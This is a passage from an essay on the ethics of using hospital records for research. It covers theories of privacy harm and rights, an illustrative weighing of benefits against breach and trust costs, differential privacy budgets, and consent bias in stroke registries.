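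Those who do share the intuition that something bad has happened need not explain it by desire. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, points out that an honest relationship might be on the list of things that make a life go well, whether or not one wants them. Bob would then lack something on the list. But the psychiatric patient has no relationship with the researcher, so a list theorist who thinks the patient is worse off probably has to put privacy itself on the list.

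The philosopher Julie Inness thinks privacy is always good for a person. If privacy were just separation from others, Robinson Crusoe would have had far more of it than he wanted, yet she finds it hard to imagine him thanking the first person he met for relieving him of his privacy. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, Kevin Macnish (2018) answers that privacy concerns only some facts about a person, so a rescuer who notices Crusoe's beard doesn't invade his privacy. Macnish adds that people often give up privacy for something better, such as the intimacy gained by showing a friend a personal letter.

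So a list theorist can hold that privacy is good and still accept that losing some of it is often worthwhile, for example in exchange for intimacy. The psychiatric patient lost privacy and gained no intimacy in return. But the theorist still has to say how bad it is for him that a stranger knows something about him for a week. If she answers that it depends on how much he would mind, the good on her list starts to look like the satisfaction of a desire.

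### Distress and use

Lawyers need a more definite account of harm because courts have to decide whom to compensate. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, Ryan Calo (2011) argues that nearly all privacy harms are either subjective or objective. Subjective harm is the perception of unwanted observation and the anxiety, embarrassment or fear that comes with it. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person, as in identity theft or when a leak exposes an undercover agent. He compares their relationship to that between assault and battery. Someone who fears being watched is largely afraid of what others may do with what they learn.

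Calo's definition separates privacy harms from privacy violations. A man with paranoid schizophrenia who wrongly believes he is under surveillance suffers a subjective privacy harm. The victim of a hidden peeping Tom has her privacy violated, but Calo doubts that she is harmed. The same reasoning applies to the psychiatric patient, who felt nothing and had nothing used against them. But if the hospital announced that researchers might be reading its files, thousands of patients could suffer subjective harm even if the researchers never opened one.

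Calo suggests measuring subjective harm by how much people dislike the observation and how extensive they think it is. He gives a nineteenth-century case as an example of brief but very unwelcome observation. A doctor brought a friend to a birth, and the mother assumed the friend was a medical professional. She presumably felt no distress about the friend's presence until she later learned the truth, yet it is strange to think that only the person who told her harmed her.

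A person can also suffer objective harm without noticing. Suppose the researcher mentions the psychiatric stay to a friend who runs a company, and the friend quietly drops the patient's job application. The patient never learns why he didn't get an interview. *Recognizing Privacy Harm* (Zeide 2026) discusses algorithms that similarly exclude people from opportunities they never see. Even a hedonist can count this as harm, since a better job might have made the patient happier. Foos was therefore too quick to conclude that his guests were unharmed because they were unaware. The perfect voyeur example also requires that nobody uses what he learned, and Foos's guests could not check that.

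Richard Posner, a judge and one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, is less sympathetic to people who want to keep secrets. In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Posner (2008) separates a pure interest in concealing personal information from an instrumental interest, which rests on the fear that someone will use the information. He imagines that a stranger in a remote country sees secretly taken nude photographs of a woman and then destroys them. She has suffered no practical harm. If she finds out and is upset, he counts her distress as a harm even if it has no rational basis, because it is real, like nightmares after a horror movie. She would have a stronger grievance if the stranger used the photographs to blackmail her.

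But Posner thinks the instrumental interest in privacy is often disreputable. People hide a serious illness from a future spouse or a criminal record from an employer. In his economic writing of the 1970s, he compared this to a seller hiding defects in his goods. The other party makes a worse bargain than they would with full information, and a law that protects the secret helps mislead them. Himma reports in *Privacy Versus Security* that writers in this tradition think the law should not protect such interests because doing so is inefficient.

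On this view, the psychiatric patient might have no good claim to hide his stay in hospital from an employer. But employers may badly overestimate what they can learn from a month in hospital twenty years ago, so the information could make their decisions worse. The economic argument also partly supports medical confidentiality, because patients who expect their doctors to talk will tell them less, and the doctors will then have worse information when treating them. None of this shows that the researcher did wrong, since the researcher isn't making a bargain with the patient and, by staying silent, gives other patients no reason to withhold information.

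Some critics think that looking for harm is a mistake. Seynhaeve (2022), in *The ethics of data privacy*, argues that consequentialist arguments about data end in stalemate because we don't agree on what counts as harm and don't know how to predict it, especially with new technology. He proposes deliberating about the values at stake and testing the results against respect for persons. He is right that predictions are poor, but respect for persons doesn't obviously settle the psychiatric patient's case any faster, because people also disagree about whether it is disrespectful to read a stranger's file for a good reason and keep quiet.

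### A right not to be looked at

Rights theorists don't need to find a harm to say that the researcher wronged the patient, but it is surprisingly hard to say which right she violated. Judith Jarvis Thomson begins *The right to privacy* (1975) by remarking that "nobody seems to have any very clear idea what it is". She suggests that there is no single right to privacy. On her account, someone who uses a special device to look at a picture locked in your safe violates your property rights, which include a right that others not look at what you own. Someone who watches you through the walls of your house with an X-ray device violates your rights over your own person.

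Thomson accepts that people have a right to privacy, but she thinks it consists of these other rights. According to Pomona College course notes on her article, you have the right to privacy because you have the others, not the other way around. She also thinks people can waive these rights by what they do. According to the same notes, a person waives her right not to be looked at when she walks down the street, but not when she is inside her house.

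Thomson's account applies easily to Foos, who looked at people's bodies in rooms they had rented. It applies less clearly to the psychiatric file, because the patient probably doesn't own the hospital's records, and reading notes about a man is not looking at him. Thomson thinks nobody violates a man's right to privacy simply by *knowing* something about him. The patient's best complaint may be that the hospital broke a confidence, after leading him to believe that what he said would stay with the people treating him. That would make the hospital the main wrongdoer, and the researcher at most its accomplice.

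Persson and Savulescu (2022) argue in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* that no such right can exist. They define it as a right that outsiders not acquire information that a person reserves for themselves and a few others. Rights, they argue, require other people to act or not to act, and acquiring information isn't an action, because it means being caused to be in a certain state, as when someone with open eyes can't help seeing what is in front of them. On their view, we can have rights against the means people use to get information and the uses they make of it, but not against their acquiring it.

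Persson and Savulescu's favorite illustration is God, who is supposed to know everything about everyone and to be morally perfect. If people had a right to privacy, God would violate it constantly. The two philosophers think Christians have never complained about this because a perfect being would use only acceptable means and put the knowledge to the best use.

Critics have replied with the case of a person lying naked and helpless in the street. Someone who comes upon her by accident and sees her for a moment does no wrong, but surely does wrong if he stands there and stares. Björn Lundgren argues in *Why Extending Actions through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy* (2021) that extending the look can violate her right to privacy, even on Persson and Savulescu's own definition. They reply that continuing to look is an action, so it may well violate *some* right, but the extra information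 he gains does not.

Both sides condemn the man who stares, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The argument from God doesn't help the researcher much, because opening a named file is an action she could have chosen not to take. Persson and Savulescu don't explain in general which ways of getting information are wrong, so their argument doesn't settle whether it was wrong to open the file.

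Himma keeps a separate right to informational privacy. It requires others not to *try* to get certain kinds of information about a person who can reasonably expect privacy, unless they have consent or some other legitimate authorization. The researcher therefore violates the patient's right unless the hospital or an ethics committee could legitimately authorize her to read the file. The right isn't absolute. Himma thinks a more important right can justify infringing it, but good consequences alone never can. A psychologist should keep a patient's secret even if revealing it might prevent a minor theft, but not if she knows revealing it is necessary to prevent a murder. A defender of the kidney study would have to show that future kidney patients have a *right* to the research, which is harder than showing that it would do them good.

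### Data that nobody looks at

Suppose now that the hospital copies all million files, names included, to the researcher's server, but her funding ends the same afternoon and she never opens any of them. The patients have lost some privacy if privacy means control over their information, but not if privacy is lost only when someone accesses that information.

This became a political question in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting phone and internet data in bulk. Critics called it a massive invasion of privacy, but officials of the National Security Agency (NSA) saw no threat to privacy in collecting the data. Macnish thinks the two sides were using different definitions of privacy, and that the access account, which favors the officials, is correct.

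Macnish asks you to imagine leaving your diary in a coffee shop and coming back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. You panic, but she hands it over and explains that she kept it shut and made sure nobody else read it. You had no control over the diary for thirty minutes, but Macnish thinks you lost no privacy.

He doesn't conclude that the agencies did nothing wrong. Losing control of information makes people feel vulnerable, and they are vulnerable, because somebody may read it later. He thinks that taking control of people's information can be more harmful than violating their privacy. A consequentialist can accept all of this without settling the definition of privacy. She will ask how likely it is that somebody will open the files, what they would do with them, and how the patients would feel if they heard about the copying. If nobody ever opens the files or hears about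 the copying, a hedonist will find no actual harm. A desire theorist will ask whether the patients wanted their files to stay unread or to stay in the hospital.

The case is harder for rights theorists, because it seems possible to violate someone's right to privacy without reducing her privacy. In *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, Munch gives the example of a man who hides a camera in another man's house and never watches the footage. Lundgren explains such violations by arguing that the right protects people against substantial risks to their privacy. Munch objects that the right can be violated even when the risk is close to zero. He imagines a woman who reads another woman's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. She was never likely to learn any facts from the diary, but she surely had no right to read it.

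The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks that people have a right to *robust* privacy. Someone violates this right by becoming able to invade another person's privacy, if he intends to do so now or later. Munch thinks this covers too much, because it implies that a woman who buys an X-ray device to spy on her neighbor and then changes her mind has already violated the neighbor's right. Thomson held that the violation occurs only when someone actually looks, and Munch agrees that acquiring the power to look is not enough.

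Munch himself proposes that violations of the right to privacy are acts of inquiry. To inquire is to want the answer to a question and take steps toward getting it, and gathering evidence is such a step even if one never examines the evidence. The man with the camera has begun an inquiry, while the woman with the unused device has only acquired the means for one. If the researcher had the million files copied in order to study them, she had begun an inquiry too, so she may have violated the patients' rights before her funding ended. Munch offers this only as a necessary condition, so it doesn't settle which inquiries are wrong. Awkwardly, it also implies that someone who points an X-ray machine at a wall for fun and accidentally sees his neighbor hasn't violated the neighbor's right to privacy, because he wasn't trying to find anything out. Munch answers that the same wrong can be committed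 negligently, as killing can.

Much of this debate depends on intuitions about imaginary cameras and X-ray machines. In *Privacy: Concept, Right, and Underlying Values*, Molly Powell (2025) argues that philosophers have relied too heavily on thought experiments and intuitions to define the right to privacy, though the method may be suitable for defining the concept. A consequentialist has reason to agree. Hare would want to explain why people think the hidden camera violates a right by pointing to the usual effects of hidden cameras.

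Menges (2024) also refines the control theory of privacy in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, which holds that others may not make personal information about us flow unless the flow expresses our deep self and doesn't conflict with it. If a hospital copies a man's file without asking him, that flow hardly expresses his deep self, even if he would have approved.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argues in her theory of contextual integrity that each setting where people share information has norms about who may pass what kind of information about whom, to whom, and on what terms. A patient expects his doctor to tell a specialist about his depression, but not to tell his employer. Under her theory, privacy requires that information flow according to these norms. People can therefore object to a disclosure even when the recipient is discreet, while much sharing violates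 nobody's privacy because it follows the norms.

On this theory, the copying could violate the patients' privacy before anyone opened a file, because moving records from a hospital to a researcher's server is itself a flow of information. Whether it did depends on the norms for medical records, and patients and researchers may disagree about them. Nissenbaum treats a practice that breaks existing norms as suspect, but thinks it can be justified if it serves people's interests, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting better than the old norms did. Medicine exists partly to find out which drugs damage kidneys, so a defender of the study can appeal to its purposes in a way that a seller of patient lists can't. A rule consequentialist would recognize much of this reasoning but would ask why the purposes of medicine matter apart from the good that medicine does.

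## How are a study's benefits weighed against its risks and intrusions?

The purposes of medicine may count in favor of moving a million files to a researcher's server, but a consequentialist still has to ask how much good the research will do and what it will cost. Lives saved and damage from leaks are only part of the answer. Research also affects people whose records nobody used, and it can make the public less willing to talk to doctors. For any one way of doing a study, her sum looks like this:

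*net value = expected benefit of the knowledge − expected harm to subjects − expected harm to bystanders − expected cost of lost trust*

A study's expected benefit is the chance that it finds something useful and doctors act on it, multiplied by the good this would do. This is weighed against harm to subjects, harm to bystanders and lost trust. In research on records, the harm to subjects comes mainly from leaks and misuse, while in a drug trial it is largely physical. Bystanders are people outside the study whom its findings affect, such as smokers who pay more for insurance after researchers link smoking to cancer. Trust is lost when people hear about the research and then avoid doctors or hide things from them.

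Each term measures a change from what would happen without the study, so doing no study scores zero. A positive total means only that the study is better than no study, and an act consequentialist still has to compare it with the next best design.

### A million records

Suppose a researcher wants to spend a year searching a copy of a million hospital records to find out whether two common drugs are dangerous together. Benefits and harms are measured in years of healthy life. The numbers in this example are invented, except the rate of data breaches. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian, 2016) estimates that breaches at US care providers affect about 0.02 percent of people each year.

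At that rate, 200 of the million records leak during the year. If 5 percent of the 200 people affected each lose 0.05 healthy life-years (about 18 days) to distress, fraud or discrimination, the expected harm is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 life-years. If the study has a 10 percent chance of averting 100 deaths, and each person saved gains ten years, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 100 × 10 = 100 life-years. If bystanders are not harmed, the expected net benefit is 99.5 life-years.

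Suppose that 0.1 percent of the million patients hear about the study, stop going to the doctor for a while and lose 0.1 life-years each. Together they lose 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 life-years, which cancels the study's whole gain and leaves a small net loss.

The researcher could instead send her program to the hospital, which would run it and return only totals. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a pilot system at the US Food and Drug Administration, Mini-Sentinel, that monitors medical products in a similar way. Suppose this design is less flexible and cuts the chance of a useful finding to 9 percent, but also cuts the harm from leaks to a tenth and the number of patients who avoid care to a fifth.

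| Design | Knowledge | Leaks | Lost trust | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the files; nobody avoids care | 100 | −0.5 | 0 | 99.5 |
| Copy the files; 0.1 percent avoid care | 100 | −0.5 | −100 | −0.5 |
| Search inside the hospital; 0.02 percent avoid care | 90 | −0.05 | −20 | 69.95 |
| No study | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice depends almost entirely on the trust term, the only one nobody has measured. If patients react badly to copying, the researcher should search inside the hospital. If they don't mind either design, copying scores higher, at 99.5 to 89.95.

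### What the breach rate covers

Porsdam Mann and colleagues started from the US government's list of breaches affecting 500 or more people, from the end of 2009 to April 2016. They took the number of records breached at care providers, 68,735 a year, and divided it by a population of 318.9 million. They call the result "a very rough approximation" and use it to argue that most research on records carries minimal risk.

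The breach risk to count against a study is the extra risk from making a second copy of the data or giving more people access, since the hospital's own copy could leak whether or not anyone studies it. The 0.02 percent figure doesn't measure that extra risk. Breaches by researchers are an unknown part of the total, and many of the others happened in ordinary primary care. The added risk could be far below 0.02 percent if the researcher works on the hospital's own secure system, and far above it if she keeps a million files on an unencrypted laptop.

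The published rate also depends heavily on which breaches are counted. If the hospitals' contractors are included, Porsdam Mann and colleagues' total rises to about 1.07 million records a year, or a third of a percent of the population. *Effect of Patient-Physician Relationship on Withholding Information Behavior* (Yang, Parton and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 2,546 health care breaches affecting almost 190 million patients between 2009 and 2018, which is roughly 19 million a year, or 6 percent of the population. At that rate, 60,000 of the million records would leak and the expected harm would be 150 life-years, more than the study's whole benefit. The 6 percent figure isn't the added risk of research either, but it shows that a seemingly minor technical input like the breach rate can determine whether a study's expected harm exceeds its benefit.

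Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, objects that no breach rate could account for all the harms. People may feel shame or anxiety because someone has read their records, even if nobody uses the information against them. Research can also cause harm without a breach. He gives the example of a study, based partly on patient records, which found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health system about €1,400 a year more than the average person. Such a finding could add to prejudice against obese people, including those whose records the researchers never saw. It could also encourage people to treat every meal as a medical decision.

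Ploug is right to count these effects as harm to bystanders, but bystanders can also benefit. The discovery that smoking causes lung cancer raised smokers' insurance premiums, but it also gave them a strong reason to quit. Ploug also counts unequal access to medicines among the harms of research, because drug companies neglect the diseases of the poor and price many drugs higher than poor people can afford. This inequality is harder to attribute to a particular study, because most of it would exist without that study.

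### Patients who keep things from their doctors

The trust term is hard to estimate because no one knows how patients react when researchers use their records. The closest evidence comes from surveys about privacy in general. A US government survey asks adults whether they have ever kept information from a health care provider because of concerns about the privacy or security of their medical records. Yang and colleagues analyzed answers from 11,954 people who had seen a provider in the past year. The share who said yes peaked at 13.57 percent in 2014 and was 8.65 percent in 2018.

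The fall is a little odd, because people were asked whether they had *ever* done this, and someone who truthfully said yes in 2014 should still say yes in 2018. Each survey has new respondents, but the population doesn't change that much in four years, so part of the fall probably comes from sampling or from how people remember and understand the question. Yang and colleagues also cite another analysis that put the 2014 figure at only 5 percent.

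It isn't clear that records are the main problem, either. *The Role of Health Care Experience and Consumer Information Efficacy* examines the 2011–12 round of the same survey, in which 12.33 percent said they had withheld something. Other things equal, people who rated their care fair or poor had a predicted 24 percent chance of withholding information, compared with 8 percent for those who rated it excellent. Whether the provider used electronic records made no detectable difference. *Most patients don't disclose relevant information to clinicians, study finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes another survey, in which patients' main reason for withholding information was fear that the clinician would judge them.

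People's willingness to share sensitive information seems to depend a good deal on who might see it. Healio (2024) reports that about half of the adolescents and young adults in one survey would hesitate to share such information with a provider if their parents could read it online. By contrast, *The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out Mechanism* cites research in which about eight in ten Germans were willing to share health data for science, though it warns that such results come from web surveys of doubtful quality and that many people know little about data sharing.

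Trust can fall sharply when the authorities use health data for something patients fear. The Trump administration gave the Department of Homeland Security information about noncitizens enrolled in Medicaid, a public insurance program. In autumn 2025, the health policy organization KFF and *The New York Times* surveyed 1,805 immigrants, according to the survey firm SSRS. About half of immigrant adults, and 78 percent of those who were probably undocumented, were concerned that health care providers would pass their immigration status to enforcement officials. Common Dreams reports that the share of immigrants who had skipped or delayed care rose from 22 percent in 2023 to 29 percent in 2025, and that one in five blamed immigration-related worries. No researcher was involved in the data sharing, and fear of arrest at a clinic may explain much of the rise. Still, a committee is too optimistic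 if it assumes that the effect on trust is negligible for every use of records.

None of these surveys measures how many additional people would avoid care because of a given study, which is the number the calculation requires. They probably couldn't measure it. Each round that Yang and colleagues used had roughly 2,400 respondents, which gives a margin of error of more than a percentage point. In the records example, a change of a tenth of a percentage point was enough to eliminate the benefit.

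### Putting a number on intrusion

Computer scientists have made more progress with one part of the harm to subjects, the risk from publishing results. Even aggregate results can reveal information about individuals. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) gives the example of a genetic study that publishes how common certain gene variants are among people with a disease. Someone who already has your genome can use those figures to determine with high precision whether you were in the study, and so whether you have the disease.

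An old survey technique called randomized response uses chance to protect respondents' privacy. Suppose researchers want to know how many people have used heroin. Each respondent draws a sealed envelope. Half of the envelopes contain the heroin question, and half contain a harmless question to which half of people answer yes, such as whether their phone number ends in an even digit. The interviewer hears only "yes" or "no". A heroin user says yes with a probability of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and anyone else with a probability of 0.25. A yes is therefore three times as likely from a user, but it doesn't prove that the respondent has used heroin. The researchers can still estimate the share of users. If 40 percent of all respondents say yes, they subtract the 25 points that come from the harmless question and double the remaining 15, which gives 30 percent.

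Differential privacy turns this idea into a general standard. Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's record, and a procedure *M* that computes a result and adds random noise to it. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set *S* of possible results,

*Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]*

Here *e* is about 2.718. The people running the study choose ε (epsilon), which limits how much one person's record can change the chance of any result. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, which protects everyone perfectly but makes the results useless, since they can't depend on anybody's data. The heroin survey has an ε of about 1.1, because *e* to the power 1.1 is about 3.

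Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, explain epsilon in terms of bad events, such as an insurer concluding that you smoke. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of this if you stay out of a study. If joining can affect the event only through the published results, then joining raises the chance to at most 1 × *e*^0.1, or about 1.1 percent, when ε is 0.1. When ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 percent. Because the limit is a multiple, it protects people less well against things that were already likely. At an epsilon of 1, a 30 percent chance could rise to as much as 74 percent. (Multiplying 30 by *e* gives 82, but the same limit applies to the 70 percent chance that the event doesn't happen, which can't fall below 70 ÷ *e*, or about 26 percent.)

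A consequentialist can estimate this risk in dollars. Hsu and colleagues imagine smokers who fear a $1,274 rise in their insurance premium and think there is a 20 percent chance of it even if they don't join the study. Their expected loss without joining is $254.80. Joining adds at most (*e*^ε − 1) times that amount, or about $27 when ε is 0.1 and $438 when ε is 1.

Epsilons also add up across studies, so ten studies of the same patients, each with an epsilon of 0.1, have a combined epsilon of at most 1. An ethics committee that approves them one at a time could find each of them harmless and still let the upper limit on that 1 percent risk rise to 2.7 percent. For a consequentialist, this is one of the method's most useful features, because it lets a committee track cumulative intrusion.

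A smaller epsilon requires more noise. With the standard method for counting patients, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 at an epsilon of 0.1 and 1.4 at an epsilon of 1. An error of 14 hardly matters if the two drugs injured 2,000 people, but it makes the count useless if they injured six.

Epsilon measures only part of the intrusion, though. It doesn't measure the risk that a thief will steal the original files, or the intrusion when a researcher reads a man's psychiatric notes before she computes anything. (Whether that harms him if he never finds out is a separate dispute.) It also compares a study that includes a person with the same study without him, while a full weighing of benefits and risks compares the study with no study. If researchers discover that people in a certain town tend to get cancer, every resident may pay more for insurance, including those who refused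 to take part. Each resident's own record makes almost no difference to the finding, so epsilon can be tiny even if the study costs the town a lot of money. Hsu and colleagues accept this and leave others to decide whether the study should happen.

### Who should choose epsilon?

Hsu and colleagues found that researchers had tested their methods with epsilons from 0.01 to 7, often with no explanation. A large enough epsilon gives almost no protection. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) points out that at an epsilon of about 19.61, the limit is a factor of over 300 million. According to *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), existing guidance has mostly been lists of values that others have used. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, suggest first deciding how confident an attacker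 may become about someone's secret, then calculating epsilon from that. This makes the choice easier to understand, but someone still has to decide how much confidence to allow.

Abowd and Schmutte argue that balancing accuracy against privacy is a social choice, and that economics can guide it. Abowd worked at the US Census Bureau, which announced in 2017 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. When an agency publishes statistics, everyone gets the same accuracy and privacy guarantee, so individuals can't each choose the mix they prefer. Abowd and Schmutte propose a utilitarian rule under which the agency adds up what accuracy and privacy are worth to everyone, and increases privacy until the benefit of a little more would equal the harm from lost accuracy.

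Abowd and Schmutte's main example is Title I, a US program that gives school districts money based on how many disadvantaged children they have. Publishing exact counts may reveal which children are poor, but adding noise to the counts gives some districts too much money and others too little. Abowd and Schmutte value privacy at $1,400 per child for each unit of epsilon, the measure of privacy loss. That is roughly what identity theft costs a victim.

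With equal weight on privacy and accuracy, the best epsilon is 2.52, and the typical error is $2,509 per district, or about 70 cents per student. If accuracy gets more weight because misdirected money affects everyone, the best epsilon is 4.74 and the error falls to 38 cents per student. Privacy advocates usually recommend an epsilon below 1. At 0.1, the typical error is about $63,000 per district, or $18 per student, enough for seven days of school lunches. A planner using Abowd and Schmutte's formula would have to give privacy about 16,000 times as much weight to arrive at an epsilon of 0.1.

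This argument against the advocates is weaker than it seems. The $1,400 is the loss to someone who has already become a victim, and multiplying it by the chance of becoming one would put an even lower price on privacy. But the figure counts only identity theft and leaves out other harms, such as a child's embarrassment when classmates learn that her family is poor.

The units are a bigger problem. Abowd and Schmutte measure inaccuracy by squared error, so the misdirected money enters the sum in squared dollars while privacy enters in dollars. Giving the two equal weight therefore has no clear meaning. Doing the same calculation in cents changes the best epsilon from 2.52 to about 11.7. They offer the example as an illustration and say that much better measurements are needed, including of the value of accurate statistics, on which they found almost no evidence. The problem with units doesn't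 affect their general rule, but it means the example doesn't show that 2.52 is the right epsilon for schools.

A rights theorist could use epsilon differently, as a ceiling that no benefit may justify exceeding. But she can't set the ceiling at zero. Abowd and Schmutte cite proofs that useful statistics always involve some loss of privacy, on any serious formal definition of privacy. A right against *any* loss would therefore rule out the census and most medical research. Once she allows some loss, she needs a reason to stop at one number and not a slightly higher one, and it is hard to see what reason she could give without appealing to consequences.

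### Can anyone fill in the numbers?

The most obvious objection to the full sum is that nobody knows the probabilities. A consequentialist can often get around this by working out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the answer. In the records example, at a breach rate of 0.02 percent, the chance of a useful finding would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.05 percent before the harm from leaks outweighed the benefit. A committee that accepted the other inputs would not need to settle whether the chance was 10 percent or 5 percent.

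This doesn't work for trust, because a plausible error too small for any survey to detect would change which design comes out best. A consequentialist can probably do no better than to choose a design that does fairly well under every reasonable estimate of the effect on trust. Searching the data inside the hospital is such a design. It gives up about ten life-years if patients don't mind their data being copied, but avoids a disaster if they do.

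There is also no agreed scale for comparing a death with an unwanted look at someone's file. The example used healthy life-years, but a loss of privacy has no set value in life-years. Suppose having a stranger search your records without permission is bad in itself, even if you never learn of it. Leaving trust aside, the study is 99.5 life-years ahead, which is about 52 minutes for each of the million patients. So anyone who approves of copying the files is assuming that the intrusion is less bad, on average, than losing 52 minutes of healthy life. People can use this calculation to see what they disagree about, but not to settle who is right. Many would accept the assumption for a search by a computer program but balk at it for a person reading their psychiatric notes.

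Some people will object that no number of lost minutes could add up to a death. A utilitarian has to accept that a large enough number could. Refusing to add up small losses would help the researcher, since a million slight intrusions could then never outweigh the deaths she might prevent. But before the study begins, nobody knows whose lives it would save. For any one patient, the benefit is a tiny chance of avoiding a fatal drug combination, which is as small as the intrusion. Someone who refuses to add up small losses has to say whether to compare what people can expect beforehand or what happens to them in the end, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

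Adding up benefits and harms across people can also hide large harms to a few. In Abowd and Schmutte's model, only the average value of privacy matters. An average of $1,400 could mean that everyone has a modest interest in privacy, or that 1 percent of people would lose $140,000 each and the rest would lose nothing. The model gives the same epsilon in both cases. The noise added to protect privacy is about as large for a district with 20 disadvantaged children as for one with 20,000, so only the small district is likely to notice its effect. A prioritarian could give extra weight to people who are badly off, but would first have to identify them, which may require the very data the agency is trying to protect.

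Finally, the researcher who wants to do a study usually knows the most about its likely benefits. Ploug lists many ways a promising study can do no good: it may only confirm what doctors already know, find nothing, go out of date before anyone uses it, or lead to a treatment that few patients can afford. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who are much keener on research with records, also note a surprising amount of waste in biomedical research from poor methods, badly chosen topics and biased reporting. If the researcher says that her study has a 10 percent chance of saving 100 lives and the true chance is 1 percent, the expected benefit falls from 100 life-years to 10, and a loss of trust only a tenth as large is enough to cancel it.

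An ethics committee can check a researcher's forecast of a study's benefits by asking outside experts for their own estimates and by looking at how often similar studies have changed what doctors do. Recording the forecast before the study starts and comparing it with the result some years later would be better still. A single study proves little, since a study with a true 10 percent chance of changing treatment usually won't change it. But if a hospital has approved 200 studies that were each given a 10 percent chance, and only two have changed anyone's treatment, the committee has good reason to divide the next such forecast by ten.

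## What does requiring consent cost?

Asking for consent takes staff and money, can delay treatment, and leaves out everyone who refuses, never replies or dies before anyone reaches them. A consequentialist has to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits of asking, such as deterring abuse. Hospitals that let researchers use records without asking may also lose patients' trust.

### The Canadian stroke registry

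In the early 2000s, 20 Canadian hospitals began collecting data on stroke patients in a shared registry. Nurses had to get consent from each patient or, if the patient couldn't give it, from someone who could decide for them. Tu, Willison and colleagues (2004) reported the results in *Impracticability of informed consent in the registry of the Canadian Stroke Network*. In the first phase, 39.3 percent of 4,285 eligible patients enrolled, and in the second, 50.6 percent of 2,823 did. Of the patients who enrolled, 6.9 percent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 percent of those who didn't. An estimate of the risk of dying based only on enrolled patients would therefore have been far too low.

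The registry spent about 500,000 Canadian dollars on consent. *Ethical issues in implementation research*, an article on consent in studies of how health care is delivered, puts this at a quarter of the budget. Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, report that the selection bias was bad enough for the researchers to abandon their follow-up surveys and stop linking the registry to other records.

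Most of the missing patients had not refused to take part. In the second phase, nurses never approached 30 percent of eligible patients, who had died, had gone home or could not be found after several attempts. Of the patients nurses did approach, 17 percent refused and another 11 percent could not take part because of language or communication problems, which are common after a stroke. About a tenth of the missing patients had died before a nurse could ask them, so patients' choices do not explain all of the gap in death rates.

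The share of approached patients who agreed also varied between hospitals, from 25 to 95 percent, and nurses reached more patients where the emergency department told them about new arrivals. Some of the lost participation therefore came from poor recruitment, which better organization could have improved. But even a well-run hospital will struggle to get consent from patients who die within an hour of arriving.

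### How missing patients distort a result

Consent bias is error in a study's results that arises because people who consent differ from those who do not. The damage depends on what the researchers want to know.

In an invented example, 1,000 stroke patients take drug A and 150 die, while another 1,000 take drug B and 100 die. A registry enrolls 60 percent of the survivors but only 30 percent of those who die. In a second version, drug A kills quickly, so nurses enroll only 20 percent of the patients who die on it.

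| | Deaths on drug A | Deaths on drug B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 1.59 |
| Registry, same losses on both drugs | 45 of 555 (8.1%) | 30 of 570 (5.3%) | 1.59 |
| Registry, more deaths missed on drug A | 30 of 540 (5.6%) | 30 of 570 (5.3%) | 1.06 |

The odds of dying are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors, and the odds ratio compares the odds on the two drugs. If the registry misses deaths equally often on both drugs, it gets both death rates badly wrong but still gives the right odds ratio. If it misses more of the deaths on drug A, the danger of drug A almost disappears. In general,

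*odds ratio in the registry = true odds ratio × (A₁ × B₂) ÷ (A₂ × B₁)*

where A₁ and B₁ are the shares of deaths on each drug that the registry includes, and A₂ and B₂ are the shares of survivors. In the last row of the table, the correction is (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3), or two thirds.

Enrolling more patients doesn't solve this. A registry a thousand times as large that lost patients at the same rates would still give an odds ratio of 1.06, with a narrower confidence interval. The researchers also can't work out the correction from the registry alone, because the correction depends on people who aren't in it.

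### What other studies have found

Kho and colleagues found 17 studies with usable data that had asked patients for access to their medical records and then compared those who agreed with those who didn't. Of the 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9 percent consented, but the share ranged from 36.6 to 92.9 percent in individual studies.

The differences between patients who consented and those who didn't followed no clear pattern. Seven of the 16 studies that looked at age found no difference. Women were more likely than men to consent in two studies and less likely in four. All six studies that looked at health found a difference, but the consenting patients were sicker in some and healthier in others, so a researcher can't assume that the missing patients are the sickest and adjust for that.

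Newer studies haven't produced a consistent pattern either. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *REPRESENT*, examined a program in which Geneva's university hospital wrote to 44,819 people after their stay to ask whether researchers could use their data. Only 23 percent signed the form, about 6 percent refused, and 64 percent didn't respond. Compared with people who didn't respond, the signers were older, more often Swiss, nearly twice as likely to have cancer, and less likely to have dementia. About 2 percent of each group later died, so the large gap in deaths in the Canadian registry did not appear in Geneva, possibly because the hospital wrote only to people who had survived their stay.

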